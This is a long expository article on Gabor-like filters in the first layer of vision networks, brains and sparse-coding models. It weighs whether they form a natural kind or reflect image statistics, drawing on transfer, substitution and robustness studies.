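# Gabor-like filters in the first layer of vision networks: a natural kind or a consequence of image statistics?

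## What Gabor-like filters are, where they appear, and what is in dispute

A Gabor-like filter is a small grid of numbers that gives a large output when laid over an image patch containing an edge or stripe of a particular width and orientation, and a small output for most other patterns. It is named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, who in 1946 proposed describing signals as sums of short bursts of a wave. Such filters appear in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, in statistical models of photographs, and in artificial neural networks that were not designed to detect edges. They have become the standard example of a structure that separate learning systems develop independently. Researchers disagree about whether this recurrence shows that the filters are a real category, which any good visual system would discover, or only that all these systems received similar images.

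### Filters, convolution and the first layer

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. A filter is a smaller grid of numbers, called weights. Applying a filter to a patch of the image means multiplying each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it and adding up the products. The sum is large when bright pixels fall on positive weights and dark pixels on negative ones. The filter therefore works as a template, and displaying its weights as a small image shows roughly what it detects.

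Convolution repeats this operation across the image with the same weights at every position. The output is a grid showing where the image resembles the template. (Mathematicians flip the filter before sliding it, but most network software doesn't, which makes no difference to what a network can learn.) A filter that picks out vertical edges in the top left corner therefore also picks them out in the bottom right.

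A convolutional neural network stacks many such operations, with a simple step after each, often replacing every negative output with zero. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on some task, such as naming the object in a photograph. The first layer acts directly on pixels, so people can view its filters as small images. Later layers act on the outputs of earlier ones, so their weights can't be read directly as images.

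The first layer of AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, has 96 filters. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in 3 colour channels and is applied at every fourth pixel of a 224 by 224 image. Each has 363 weights, so the layer has just under 35,000 of the network's 60 million. Each weight started as a random draw from a narrow normal distribution centred on zero.

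### The Gabor formula

A Gabor filter in the strict sense is a wave multiplied by a Gaussian, the bell-shaped bump of statistics. At horizontal position x and vertical position y, in pixels from the centre, its weight is

g(x, y) = exp( −(x′² + γ²y′²) / (2σ²) ) · cos( 2πx′/λ + ψ )

where x′ = x cos θ + y sin θ and y′ = −x sin θ + y cos θ. The exponential is the bump, the cosine is the wave, and the primed coordinates are the ordinary ones after a rotation. Five parameters fix the filter:

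- σ, the width, sets how far the bump extends before it fades out.
- λ, the wavelength, is the distance in pixels from one bright stripe to the next.
- θ, the orientation, is the angle of the direction in which the wave rises and falls. The stripes run at right angles to it, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes.
- ψ, the phase, slides the wave along under the bump. With ψ = 0 a bright stripe sits on the centre, which suits a thin bar; a shift of a quarter cycle puts the boundary between bright and dark there, which suits an edge.
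- γ, the aspect ratio, sets the shape of the bump. At 1 it is round, and below 1 it stretches along the stripes.

Take a 7 by 7 filter with σ = 2, λ = 4, θ = 0, ψ = 0 and γ = 1. Its weights, rounded to two places, are:

| | x = −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 3 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.54 | 0 |
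| 0 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.61 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.54 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | −0.37 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 | −0.37 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 | −0.20 | 0 |

If the image is black (0) apart from a white (1) vertical bar, one pixel wide, through the centre, the output is the sum of the central column, about 4.63 before rounding. If the bar is horizontal instead, the output is the sum of the central row, about −0.21. A network that replaces negative outputs with zero would then pass on zero. The output also depends on the bar's position. If the vertical bar moves one pixel sideways, the output drops to 0, and at two pixels it is about −2.81, because the bar now lies on a negative stripe.

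The Gabor formula describes an 11 by 11 filter with five parameters and an overall strength instead of 121 free weights. *GaborNet* (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019) tested how this affects accuracy by forcing every first-layer filter of AlexNet to be an exact Gabor function whose parameters were adjusted in training. After 90 passes through the training images, the constrained network named the right object on 56.0 per cent of test images, against 56.7 per cent for the ordinary network. Exact Gabor filters therefore work nearly as well as freely learned ones on that task, although the later layers, which trained freely, may have partly compensated for the constraint.

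Filters in real systems seldom fit the Gabor formula perfectly, and vision scientists also model cortical neurons with competing formulas, such as derivatives of a Gaussian. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* covers both models. The term "Gabor-like" describes any filter that is localised, oriented and band-pass, whether or not it fits the formula exactly.

### Localised, oriented, band-pass

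These are separate properties, and a filter can have any two without the third.

A localised filter has sizeable weights only within a small area. A sine wave running across the whole image has an orientation and a frequency but is not localised. In a convolutional network, the designers impose some locality before training by choosing small filters, such as 11 by 11 pixels for a 224 by 224 image. Training could localise a filter further by making its weights fade towards zero inside that window.

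An oriented filter responds most strongly to lines at one angle. A spot detector, which has a positive centre and a ring of negative weights around it, is localised and filters out both very coarse and very fine patterns, but it responds equally to lines at every angle.

A band-pass filter responds to a middle range of spatial frequencies, meaning stripes neither too broad nor too fine. An elongated smear of positive weights is localised and oriented but not band-pass, since it responds most strongly to a uniformly bright patch. The worked filter is much closer to band-pass. If brightness is measured from mid-grey, so that bright pixels are positive and dark ones negative, its output is about 10.2 for vertical stripes of wavelength 4. The output is about −1.0 for the finest possible stripes, which are alternate columns of +1 and −1, and also for a uniform patch of +1. The uniform patch gets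 a response mostly because the grid cuts the bump off after seven pixels, and on a wider grid that response nearly vanishes.

The width of the band can be measured in octaves, where one octave is a doubling of frequency. By the formula, the filter in the worked example keeps at least half of its peak response over about 1.1 octaves. Olshausen and Field (1996) put the usual range for simple cells at one to two octaves in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*. Simple cells are neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to receive visual input. Each cell's response is roughly a weighted sum of the light in its receptive field, the patch of the visual scene to which it responds.

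Explanations of the filters often account for only one or two of the three properties, and the gap tends to become clear from which image statistics an explanation uses. Second-order statistics are the variances of pixel values and the correlations between pairs of pixels. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and the similarity fades with distance. These statistics determine how much of an image's contrast lies in coarse patterns and how much in fine ones.

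Higher-order statistics are the regularities that variances and correlations don't capture. For example, three pixels could each be black or white at random, except that the third is white exactly when the first two match. Any two of the pixels are unrelated, so the rule is visible only when all three are examined together. Sharp edges are a regularity of the same general kind. An edge arises where waves of many frequencies line up, and correlations contain no information about this alignment. Noise generated with exactly the same correlations as a photograph looks like cloud and has no edges.

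Olshausen and Field argue that many important forms of structure in natural images are higher-order. They illustrate this with principal component analysis, which finds the patterns along which image patches vary most and uses only second-order statistics. On 8 by 8 patches of natural scenes, it produced patterns that were not localised and did not yield a full set of filters resembling simple cells. An account based only on correlations between pixels therefore needs another explanation for locality.

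In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) attribute Gabor-like filters to the design of the network. They derive the filter's wave from the mathematics of convolution and add a window that confines the wave to a small area as a separate requirement.

### Where the filters turned up

The first examples came from biology. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats, and the neurons did not respond to round spots. According to the history *The life of the cortical column*, in 1958 one neuron fired rapidly as they slid a slide with a black dot into their instrument. It was responding to the moving line of shadow from the edge of the glass. In the 1990s, statistical methods produced similar filters. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field,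 1996) reported that sparse coding, which rebuilds each image patch from only a few learned patterns, gave localised, oriented, band-pass patterns on natural images. Independent component analysis, which looks for projections of the data that are as statistically independent as possible, gave similar ones later in the decade. In 2012, Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled photographs, and its first layer learned a variety of frequency- and orientation-selective filters, together with coloured blobs.

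By 2014 the result had become routine. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) wrote that networks trained on images all tend to learn Gabor filters or colour blobs first, whether they classify images or learn without labels. They added that any other outcome on natural images makes researchers suspect badly chosen training settings or a bug. This weakens the evidence, because if researchers discard or fix networks that come out differently, published networks will look more uniform than training alone would make them.

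### Natural kinds, and four views of the recurrence

Philosophers call a grouping a natural kind when it reflects the structure of the world and not merely the interests of the people doing the grouping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* contrasts gold with "footwear under $100", a category based on a buyer's budget rather than any important property of the shoes. "Natural" describes the grouping, not its members, so elements that exist only because chemists made them can still belong to natural kinds. Likewise, the artificial origin of neural networks does not prevent their filters from being a natural kind.

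The usual test of a natural kind is whether what we learn about some members lets us predict the properties of others. All samples of gold share an atomic structure that accounts for their colour, malleability and other properties, so someone who finds that one sample dissolves in mercury can expect the next to do the same. One cheap pair of shoes, by contrast, is a poor guide to another. Biological species pass the test more loosely. Sunflowers share many properties through common descent, so a gardener who has grown some knows what soil and light the next ones will need. The test appeals to scientists and philosophers because they can apply it without first agreeing on what a kind ultimately is.

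The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists support for inference as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a natural kind. It repeats John Stuart Mill's point that white things share a property without forming a kind. It also mentions jade, which many people might take for one mineral but is two.

The test for Gabor-like filters has to go beyond the three properties that define the group. Every Gabor-like filter has an orientation, because a filter without one would not be counted as Gabor-like. The interesting inferences are to other properties, for example from measurements of a cat's neurons to the range of filter shapes in a newly trained network, or from one network to how another uses its filters.

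The dispute also mixes two questions, what produces the filters and whether they belong together, and answering one may not settle the other. There are four current views. On the natural-kind view, the filters in brains, statistical models and networks belong to one real category, whose members share their properties for a common reason, so what we learn about one supports inferences about the others. On the image-statistics view, which Hadji and Wildes describe as a standard explanation, the filters reflect the structure of natural images, which consist locally of contours at many scales, and a system that learns to represent such images well will learn these filters. On the convolution view, which Hadji and Wildes themselves hold, a network that slides small windows over its input will learn such filters whatever the images contain, because waves confined to a window are the natural building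 blocks of that operation. On the several-things view, "Gabor-like" is a loose label for filters with different shapes and causes, much as "jade" is for two minerals, so there is no single recurring thing to explain.

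## The view that Gabor-like filters are a natural kind

The argument for this view starts from the observation that Gabor-like filters seem to depend little on a network's task. Yosinski and colleagues listed quite different objectives that had all produced them: naming objects in photographs, modelling which images are probable, and describing images with only a few active units. They called such features general. Last-layer features, by contrast, are specific to the dataset, because that layer has one output for each category.

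Networks trained on different objectives learn similar Gabor-like filters, so the filters do not seem to depend on the training objective. Supporters of the natural-kind view take this as a sign that the filters belong to one real category.

### The universality claim

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues turned the observation into a general hypothesis in *Zoom In* (2020). They proposed studying neural networks as biologists study cells, by examining single units and the connections between them, and made three claims that they labelled speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that a unit or combination of units responds to. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits that carry out recognisable computations. The third, which they call universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and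 tasks.

In "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits", Olah and colleagues argued for universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks, starting from Gabor filters. They took it as widely accepted that vision models trained on natural images learn these filters in the first layer. If later layers also contain meaningful features, they argued, it would hardly be surprising for those to recur too. They showed two features from later layers, in AlexNet and in three networks of other designs. Curve detectors respond to a curved boundary at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. The team also saw low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365 instead of ImageNet, the image collection AlexNet learned from. They described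 all this evidence as anecdotal, and said they did not know whether the recurrence of low-level features was the exception or the rule.

Much of how researchers study neural networks depends on the answer. Biologists can study cells in general because the cells of different species have much the same parts. Similarly, Olah and colleagues suggest that if universality holds in its strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applies to every model. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few important models and hope they stop changing every year.

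Claiming that a feature is universal is weaker than claiming that it belongs to a natural kind, because a feature could recur everywhere and still support few inferences about anything else. The same group was more cautious about kinds. In *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) sorted the 1,056 units in the first five layers of one network into families such as Gabor filters and curves. They suspected that some of the families were real but called many others categories of convenience, and they asked whether the families reflect fundamental clusters or only a taxonomy that people find helpful. Philosophers have studied this question for much longer, mostly with biological species in mind.

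### Boyd's account of kinds, applied to the filters

Gabor-like filters are more like a species than a chemical element, because their shapes vary and few fit the Gabor formula exactly. Gold is an easy case for a theory of kinds because every sample of gold, and nothing else, has its atomic number. Species have no such feature, and albino or flightless sparrows still belong to their species.

In the late 1980s the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an account that covers such cases, the homeostatic property cluster. The account has several steps:

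- Certain properties occur together more often than chance would produce. Sparrows tend to share a size, a beak shape, a song and a diet.
- Something keeps the properties together. In sparrows this includes interbreeding, common descent and a shared course of development. Boyd calls such a mechanism homeostatic, by analogy with the processes that hold body temperature steady.
- No single property is essential. An individual can lack one or two and still belong, and some borderline cases may have no right answer.
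- Because the mechanism also acts on members that nobody has examined, an observer who finds some of the properties in a new case can expect the others.

Boyd (1991) argued that clusters of this sort should be treated like traditional natural kinds if they matter for explanation or for inference from known cases to new ones. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015) explain that members need only resemble one another enough, as long as particular causes in the world produce the resemblance. Those causes support inferences about the kind. Ereshefsky and Reydon add that Boyd's kinds are partly a product of human interests, since what scientists want to explain affects where they draw a boundary, while the causes in nature limit where they can usefully draw it.

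For the filters, the cluster must include properties beyond the three that define the group, such as closeness to the Gabor formula. *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs* reports an average correlation of 0.89 between a network's learned filters and the Gabor functions fitted to them, which leaves about a fifth of the variation in a filter's weights unexplained. This is a favourable case, because the network had an extra filtering stage before the layer, and without that stage the layer also contained round, unoriented filters.

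*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* also reports that Gabor filters, both in InceptionV1 and in other vision models, almost always come with a partner whose weights are the negative of theirs. Because the network replaces negative outputs with zero, a filter that responds to an edge outputs nothing when the edge's dark and bright sides are swapped, but its partner does respond. Units in the next layer add the two outputs, so they respond to the edge whichever side is dark. These units resemble the complex cells of the visual cortex, which respond to an oriented edge largely regardless of its exact position. None of this could have been predicted from the definition of "Gabor-like" alone.

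The mechanism is harder to specify. The best candidate is the process that adjusts the filters, which is training in a network and some mixture of evolution and development in an animal. The system has to describe images through many small windows with a limited number of units, so this process would favour filters that give later stages useful information their neighbours don't. If a filter drifted into a uniform smear, its output would mostly duplicate that of other filters, and further adjustment would tend to push it back towards a more useful shape. This proposal is plausible but only an outline, and the rival views are all more specific proposals about what pushes filters towards useful shapes.

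Supporters of the natural-kind view may not need a complete mechanism. Slater (2015), in *Natural Kindness*, argues that causal mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for the role that kinds play in science, and that what matters is whether a cluster of properties is stable. If he is right, the filters in a cat and in AlexNet could form one kind even if no shared process produced them, provided that their properties reliably occur together. Philosophers who do require a mechanism disagree about whether it must be the same in every member. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, denies that Boyd's clusters define natural kinds. He treats them as the form that some natural kinds take in the world, so fitting Boyd's pattern would not be enough to show that the filters are a natural kind.

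The view therefore implies that anyone who knows other networks trained on photographs should be able to predict several properties of a new one's first layer before inspecting it. The filters should cover a range of orientations and include opposite-signed pairs. They should also work in a different network, and Gabor functions should be able to replace them with little loss in performance. Researchers have tested the last two predictions directly.

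### Moving a first layer from one network to another

Yosinski and colleagues measured how general each layer is by copying it into a network trained on a different task. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves, A and B, each with 500 categories and about 645,000 images, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network into a new network, kept their weights fixed, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights. If the new network did as well on B as one trained on B from the start, they considered the copied layers general with respect to B.

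A network trained on one half from the start named the right category for 62.5 per cent of test images. Copying the first layer, or the first two, from a network trained on the other half left accuracy almost unchanged. Copying three layers lowered it slightly, and copying four to seven lowered it further. As a control, the researchers also copied layers back into a network trained on the same half. Accuracy still fell when the split came in the middle layers, which showed that part of the fall came from separating layers that had adapted to each other. There was no such loss when the split came after layer one or two.

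In a harder version of the experiment, one group contained 551 categories of man-made objects and the other 449 categories of natural ones. Copying layers between these groups reduced accuracy more than copying between random halves, and the loss grew faster with each layer. By the last copied layer, accuracy had dropped by 25 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the random halves.

These results give qualified support for inferring from one network to another. The second layer transferred between the random halves as well as the first did, so success in this test isn't unique to Gabor filters. The experiment also transferred the whole first layer, which contains colour blobs as well as Gabor filters. Because the researchers trained new upper layers each time, they showed only that later layers can learn to use another network's filters, not that two networks use their filters in the same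 way. However, accuracy fell when they froze random filters in the first layer instead, so the upper layers could not fully adapt to arbitrary filters.

### Replacing learned filters with Gabor functions

A more demanding test is to replace the learned filters with Gabor functions. If the formula captures what the learned filters have in common, a network should lose little accuracy. Alekseev and Bobe found that their constrained AlexNet came within a point of the ordinary one on ImageNet. They also tried smaller networks on smaller sets of images, starting the filters from a standard bank of five frequencies and eight orientations and letting training adjust the parameters. Accuracy rose from 72.6 to 79.2 per cent on photographs of dogs and cats, and from 62.9 to 64.0 per cent on photographs of facial expressions.

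The gain shrank as the number of images grew. The dogs-and-cats set has 25,000 images, the set of faces had 250,000, and ImageNet has more than a million. The networks also differed, so this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that the formula lets a network start with something it would otherwise have to learn from many photographs. The results during training on ImageNet fit this explanation only partly. The Gabor version was well behind after five passes through the images, about two points ahead after 25, and slightly behind at the end. Alekseev and Bobe suggest instead that Gabor layers don't help when a dataset contains fewer Gabor-like features. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that ordinary AlexNet learns Gabor-like filters from ImageNet.

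Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, asked whether the substitution also makes networks harder to fool. They used adversarial attacks, which change each pixel by a small amount chosen to cause a mistake. Their Gabor layers also had adjustable parameters, but the angles stayed evenly spaced. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly, on unaltered images and under attacks that could change a pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The second column names the network design.

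| Images | Network | Unaltered, ordinary | Unaltered, Gabor | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | WideResNet | 96.6 | 96.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| SVHN | VGG16 | 96.5 | 96.2 | 5.8 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 23.6 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 46.5 | 45.2 | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet | 77.7 | 76.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG16 | 67.5 | 64.5 | 18.5 | 25.8 |

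Accuracy on unaltered images usually fell by less than a point and a half, and by about three points at worst. Robustness improved in most cases, although every network still failed on most attacked images. It improved most in VGG16, where the researchers had replaced the first three layers instead of just the first.

The robustness result is weaker evidence for a natural kind than it looks. Pérez and colleagues attribute it to the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a layer's output can change when its input changes by a given amount, which was generally smaller for the Gabor filters. They then added a training penalty that shrank the constant further by narrowing each filter's bump. In the limit, this turns the filter into a single point with no orientation. Robustness improved again in most cases. So at least part of the benefit seems to come from damping small changes in the input,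 which many filters could do without being Gabor-like.

In *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019) of the University of Bristol kept the Gabor filters fixed. They added a misleading clue to each CIFAR-10 photograph, such as a speckle pattern whose density depended on the category. In the most extreme version, the clue was a single pixel out of 50,176. Ordinary networks scored almost perfectly while the clue was present and fell close to chance when the researchers removed it, so the networks had learned little about the shapes of the objects.

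Malhotra and colleagues then replaced the first layer of VGG16 with 64 Gabor filters, combining eight orientations, four phases and two aspect ratios. They took the bandwidths, between 1 and 1.8 octaves, from measurements of macaque visual cortex. With these filters, accuracy was much the same with and without the clue, although one type of noise still caused some difficulty and overall performance was lower. The results hardly changed across bandwidths. They concluded that the form of the filters matters, not the exact parameter values.

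If Gabor-like filters are a natural kind, this sort of inference, from a monkey's neurons to the behaviour of an artificial network, should work. However, the networks differed in more than their filters, because the ordinary ones received images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels and the Gabor network received them at 32 by 32. The study also varied the parameters only within the Gabor family, so it did not test whether some other smoothing filter would have done as well. Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) later reported in *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* that fixed banks of biological filters, Gabor filters in particular, improved accuracy by around 20 to 35 per cent on new kinds of test image.

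Kang, Baek and Paik (2026) partly answer the question about other filters in *Prewired static visual receptive fields for environment-agnostic perception*. They put fixed Gabor filters into the first layer of AlexNet and tested it on photographs, artworks, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes of object. Freeman (2026), in a commentary on that study, *Making neural networks more neural*, reports that the network recognised sketches well after training on photographs, which ordinary networks could not do. Other filters in the first layer did less well, as did Gabor filters that could change during training.

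The last finding is a problem for a simple version of the view. If training produces the same kind of filter that the researchers would have installed, learned filters should work as well as installed ones. Freeman's explanation is that training biases the weights towards the training images. First-layer filters would then have something in common across networks but also carry traces of the images each network learned from, and the formula would keep only what they have in common. This is compatible with a natural kind whose members vary, but it also suggests that the images have a considerable influence on the filters.

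Substituting a front end modelled on V1 does not always help. The VOneBlock is one such front end, with fixed Gabor filters, simulated complex cells and added random noise. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, cite earlier work in which it made networks more robust overall. But in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, adding it to an AlexNet trained partly on blurred images made no significant difference to the network's handling of filtered images or of global shape. Neither result isolates the effect of the Gabor filters, because the block also includes the simulated complex cells and noise.

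Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, tested the effect of adding a stage of Gabor filters in front of the whole network when training images are limited. They photographed ten objects on a turntable from four distances and five heights, producing 8,400 images. Each network was trained on images from one distance and tested on the other three. Each figure in the table is an average over the four training distances, with five training runs per distance.

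| Network | No Gabor stage | One set of filters | Two phases | Two phases and two scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| MobileNetV2 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 88.9 |
| ResNet18 | 92.1 | 88.2 | 91.1 | 94.4 |

AlexNet, the network with the fewest layers, gained with every version. ResNet18 gained only when the filters covered two scales as well as two phases. MobileNetV2 gained 0.2 points with two phases and 1.5 points with two scales as well. Morita and Okuno did not regard the differences as significant for either of these deeper networks. ResNet18 lost almost four points with a single set of filters. These results suggest that the useful unit is a varied population of filters, because one orientation-selective filter of the right shape is of little use without others at different scales and phases. A good account of the kind would have to describe that population.

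### Why the first layer is a stronger case than deeper features

Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors also recur, but supporters of universality lean on Gabor filters partly because people agree that they exist. *Curve Detectors*, a companion article to *Zoom In*, addresses sceptics who doubt that curve detectors exist, but treats first-layer Gabor filters as common ground. The filters act directly on pixels, so anyone can look at the weights. For deeper units, Olah and colleagues warn that two features can be highly correlated and still importantly different, as detectors of fur texture and dog bodies might be.

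The more important reason is that Gabor-like filters appear in systems too varied for a peculiarity of one training method to explain them all. The curve detectors in *Zoom In* come from convolutional networks trained by gradient descent to classify photographs. These networks have so much in common that agreement between them is weak evidence of anything beyond their shared design. Gabor-like filters also appear in sparse coding and independent component analysis, which use no labels and have no later layers, and in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys.

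The comparison with brains is less developed for deeper features. Olah and colleagues note that biologists believe curve detectors exist in animals, and that some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors might be discovered there. They wrote that if a network feature led biologists to a previously unknown type of neuron, it would be extremely strong evidence for universality. Gabor filters can't provide quite that sort of evidence, because Hubel and Wiesel found oriented cells in the cortex decades before anyone trained AlexNet, and researchers who looked at AlexNet's first layer already knew what a Gabor filter was.

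### What the view takes for granted

These arguments assume that the filters are as regular as their reputation suggests. Yosinski and colleagues were summarizing common experience when they wrote that all networks learn them, and they gave no count of how many filters in how many networks qualify. InceptionV1's first-layer filters are messier than those of other models, perhaps because little of the training signal reached the early layers.

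The evidence that the filters do not depend on the task is also limited, because the objectives that Yosinski and colleagues listed all applied to natural images. If the filters change when the images change, predictions about an unseen network will have to be conditional on its training images. Boyd's account allows such a condition, just as predictions about sparrows hold only where sparrows develop normally, but the kind would then cover less than its supporters sometimes claim.

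The kind can include living systems only if cortical cells and network filters match closely in their range of shapes, as well as in the three defining properties. The substitution experiments don't establish such a match. Malhotra and colleagues used bandwidths measured in macaques, but their network did about equally well with any bandwidth in the range, so its success could not show that networks and macaques share the same distribution of shapes.

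A critic could also accept all these facts but object that the cause lies in the images rather than the filters, and that a kind should be unified by something in its members. Whether an outside cause disqualifies a kind is a philosophical question that no transfer or substitution experiment could answer.

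## The view that natural images explain the filters: sparse coding and independent component analysis

If the image-statistics view is right, any reasonable learner exposed to photographs should develop edge filters, whether it is a brain, a statistical procedure or a network. Supporters can test this fairly directly by specifying a goal for the learner, training it on patches of photographs and examining the filters it learns.

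### Barlow's redundancy and Field's photographs

The best-known proposal for the goal came from the Cambridge physiologist Horace Barlow. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (1961), he complained that physiologists were studying sensory nerves without knowing their purpose, like someone studying a wing without knowing that birds fly. He suggested three possible purposes and gave the most space to the idea that each relay on the way to the brain recodes its messages to make them less redundant while losing little information.

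Barlow took his terms from information theory. The information in a message is −log P, where P is its probability, so a rare message carries more than a common one. A channel's capacity C is the greatest rate at which it can carry information. If messages carry H units of information on average and last for a time T, their redundancy is 1 − H/(CT), the fraction of the capacity that they leave unused. For example, two nerve fibres that each either fire or stay silent, with equal probability, at every moment can together carry up to two bits per moment. If they respond to neighbouring points that are always equally bright, they carry only one bit, so the redundancy is one half and a single fibre could carry the same information.

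Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, measured how redundant natural scenes are, which Barlow had not done. He used six photographs from England and Greece that contained no buildings or roads. He split each image into waves and found that amplitude fell roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. Doubling the frequency therefore halves the amplitude and quarters the power. But each octave-wide band covers four times the area of the band below it in the two-dimensional frequency plane, so every octave holds about the same energy. Field would expect this pattern if scenes have the same statistics at any viewing distance, because stepping back raises all the frequencies by the same factor. He added that some scenes, such as a field of grass or the night sky, would not follow the rule.

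The 1/f rule is a second-order statistic. It is a reason to use filters of many sizes with the same bandwidth in octaves, because each size then receives a similar share of the signal. It doesn't determine what that bandwidth should be or explain why the filters should be local or oriented.

Field therefore also compared different ways of coding the same images with Gabor functions. Each code had about as many filters as the images had pixels. Filters with a narrow bandwidth are large, so a code built from them covers many frequencies at few positions, while a code built from broad-band filters covers few frequencies at many positions. For each code, Field calculated how much of the total variance the most active 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the filters carried.

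The bandwidths that packed the most variance into the fewest filters depended on the images. They were the broadest ones for an artificial image of scattered dots and the narrowest for a sum of ten gratings. For the photographs, with one possible exception, they were between 0.5 and 1.5 octaves, which agrees well with the bandwidths of simple cells. A filter of this kind tends to respond either strongly or hardly at all. The distribution of its outputs has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, meaning that very large values are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance.

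Field pointed out that a sparse code moves redundancy from the relations between pixels into the uneven distribution of each filter's outputs, without removing any of it. A later stage could then save effort by using only the few strongly active filters.

Field acknowledged that six photographs are a very small sample. He also compared only Gabor functions and a variant, the log Gabor, which packed the variance more tightly at bandwidths above one octave. The study therefore found the best bandwidth for a Gabor filter but left open whether a quite different shape would do better, which could only be tested by letting the shapes change.

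### Sparse coding

Olshausen and Field let them change in their 1996 study in *Nature*. They assumed that an image patch I is a sum of patterns:

I(x, y) = Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Each φᵢ is a small image, called a basis function, and the whole set of them serves for every patch. The strengths aᵢ differ from patch to patch. The method looks for patterns that minimise this cost over many patches:

E = Σ over x, y of [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

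The squared term is the reconstruction error, the difference between the patch and its rebuilt version. The S term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every active pattern, and the constant λ sets its weight relative to the error. The constant σ sets the scale of the strengths. Olshausen and Field tried |x|, log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²) for S, with similar results. All three give a lower penalty to a code with a few large strengths than to one with many moderate ones.

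A tiny example shows the effect. Take a patch of 2 by 2 pixels whose left column has the value 1 and whose right column has the value 0. Suppose there are five patterns available. Four of them consist of a single pixel with weight 1. The fifth is a vertical bar with weight 0.71 (1/√2) on each of the two left pixels, which gives it the same overall length as the others. Two codes rebuild the patch exactly:

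- two single-pixel patterns, each with strength 1
- the bar alone, with strength 1.41

The reconstruction error is zero for both codes. With S(x) = |x| and σ = 1, the penalty is 2λ for the two pixels and 1.41λ for the bar, so the bar is the better code. If the penalty were instead the square of each strength, it would be 2λ for both codes, but only λ for a blend of all three patterns with strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71. A squared penalty therefore spreads activity across the patterns, whereas a sparsity penalty concentrates it.

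The example also shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and the penalty. With λ = 0.2, their sum is lowest when the bar's strength is 1.31 instead of 1.41. This reduces the penalty but gives the rebuilt column a brightness of 0.93 instead of 1.

Learning alternates between two steps:

- **Inference.** The patterns stay fixed while the strengths settle for one patch. Each strength changes at the rate bᵢ − Σⱼ Cᵢⱼaⱼ − (λ/σ)S′(aᵢ/σ). Here bᵢ measures how well pattern i matches the patch, Cᵢⱼ measures how much patterns i and j overlap, and S′ is the slope of the penalty. Overlapping patterns therefore suppress each other, and the penalty pushes every strength towards zero.
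- **Learning.** The strengths stay fixed while each pattern moves a little way towards what the code failed to rebuild. The change in φᵢ is proportional to aᵢ times the difference between the patch and its rebuilt version, averaged over many patches. In the example, this adds a little more weight to the left column of the bar pattern.

Without a further rule, the patterns could grow indefinitely while the strengths shrank, which would lower the penalty. Olshausen and Field therefore adjusted the length of each pattern to keep the variance of its strength constant.

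Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns, starting from random values, on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten 512-by-512-pixel photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Before training, they multiplied the amplitude of each wave by its frequency, which cancels the 1/f fall in amplitude, and faded out the very highest frequencies. Without that step, the squared error would depend mostly on the broad, low-frequency parts of the images. The patterns settled after about 400,000 patches.

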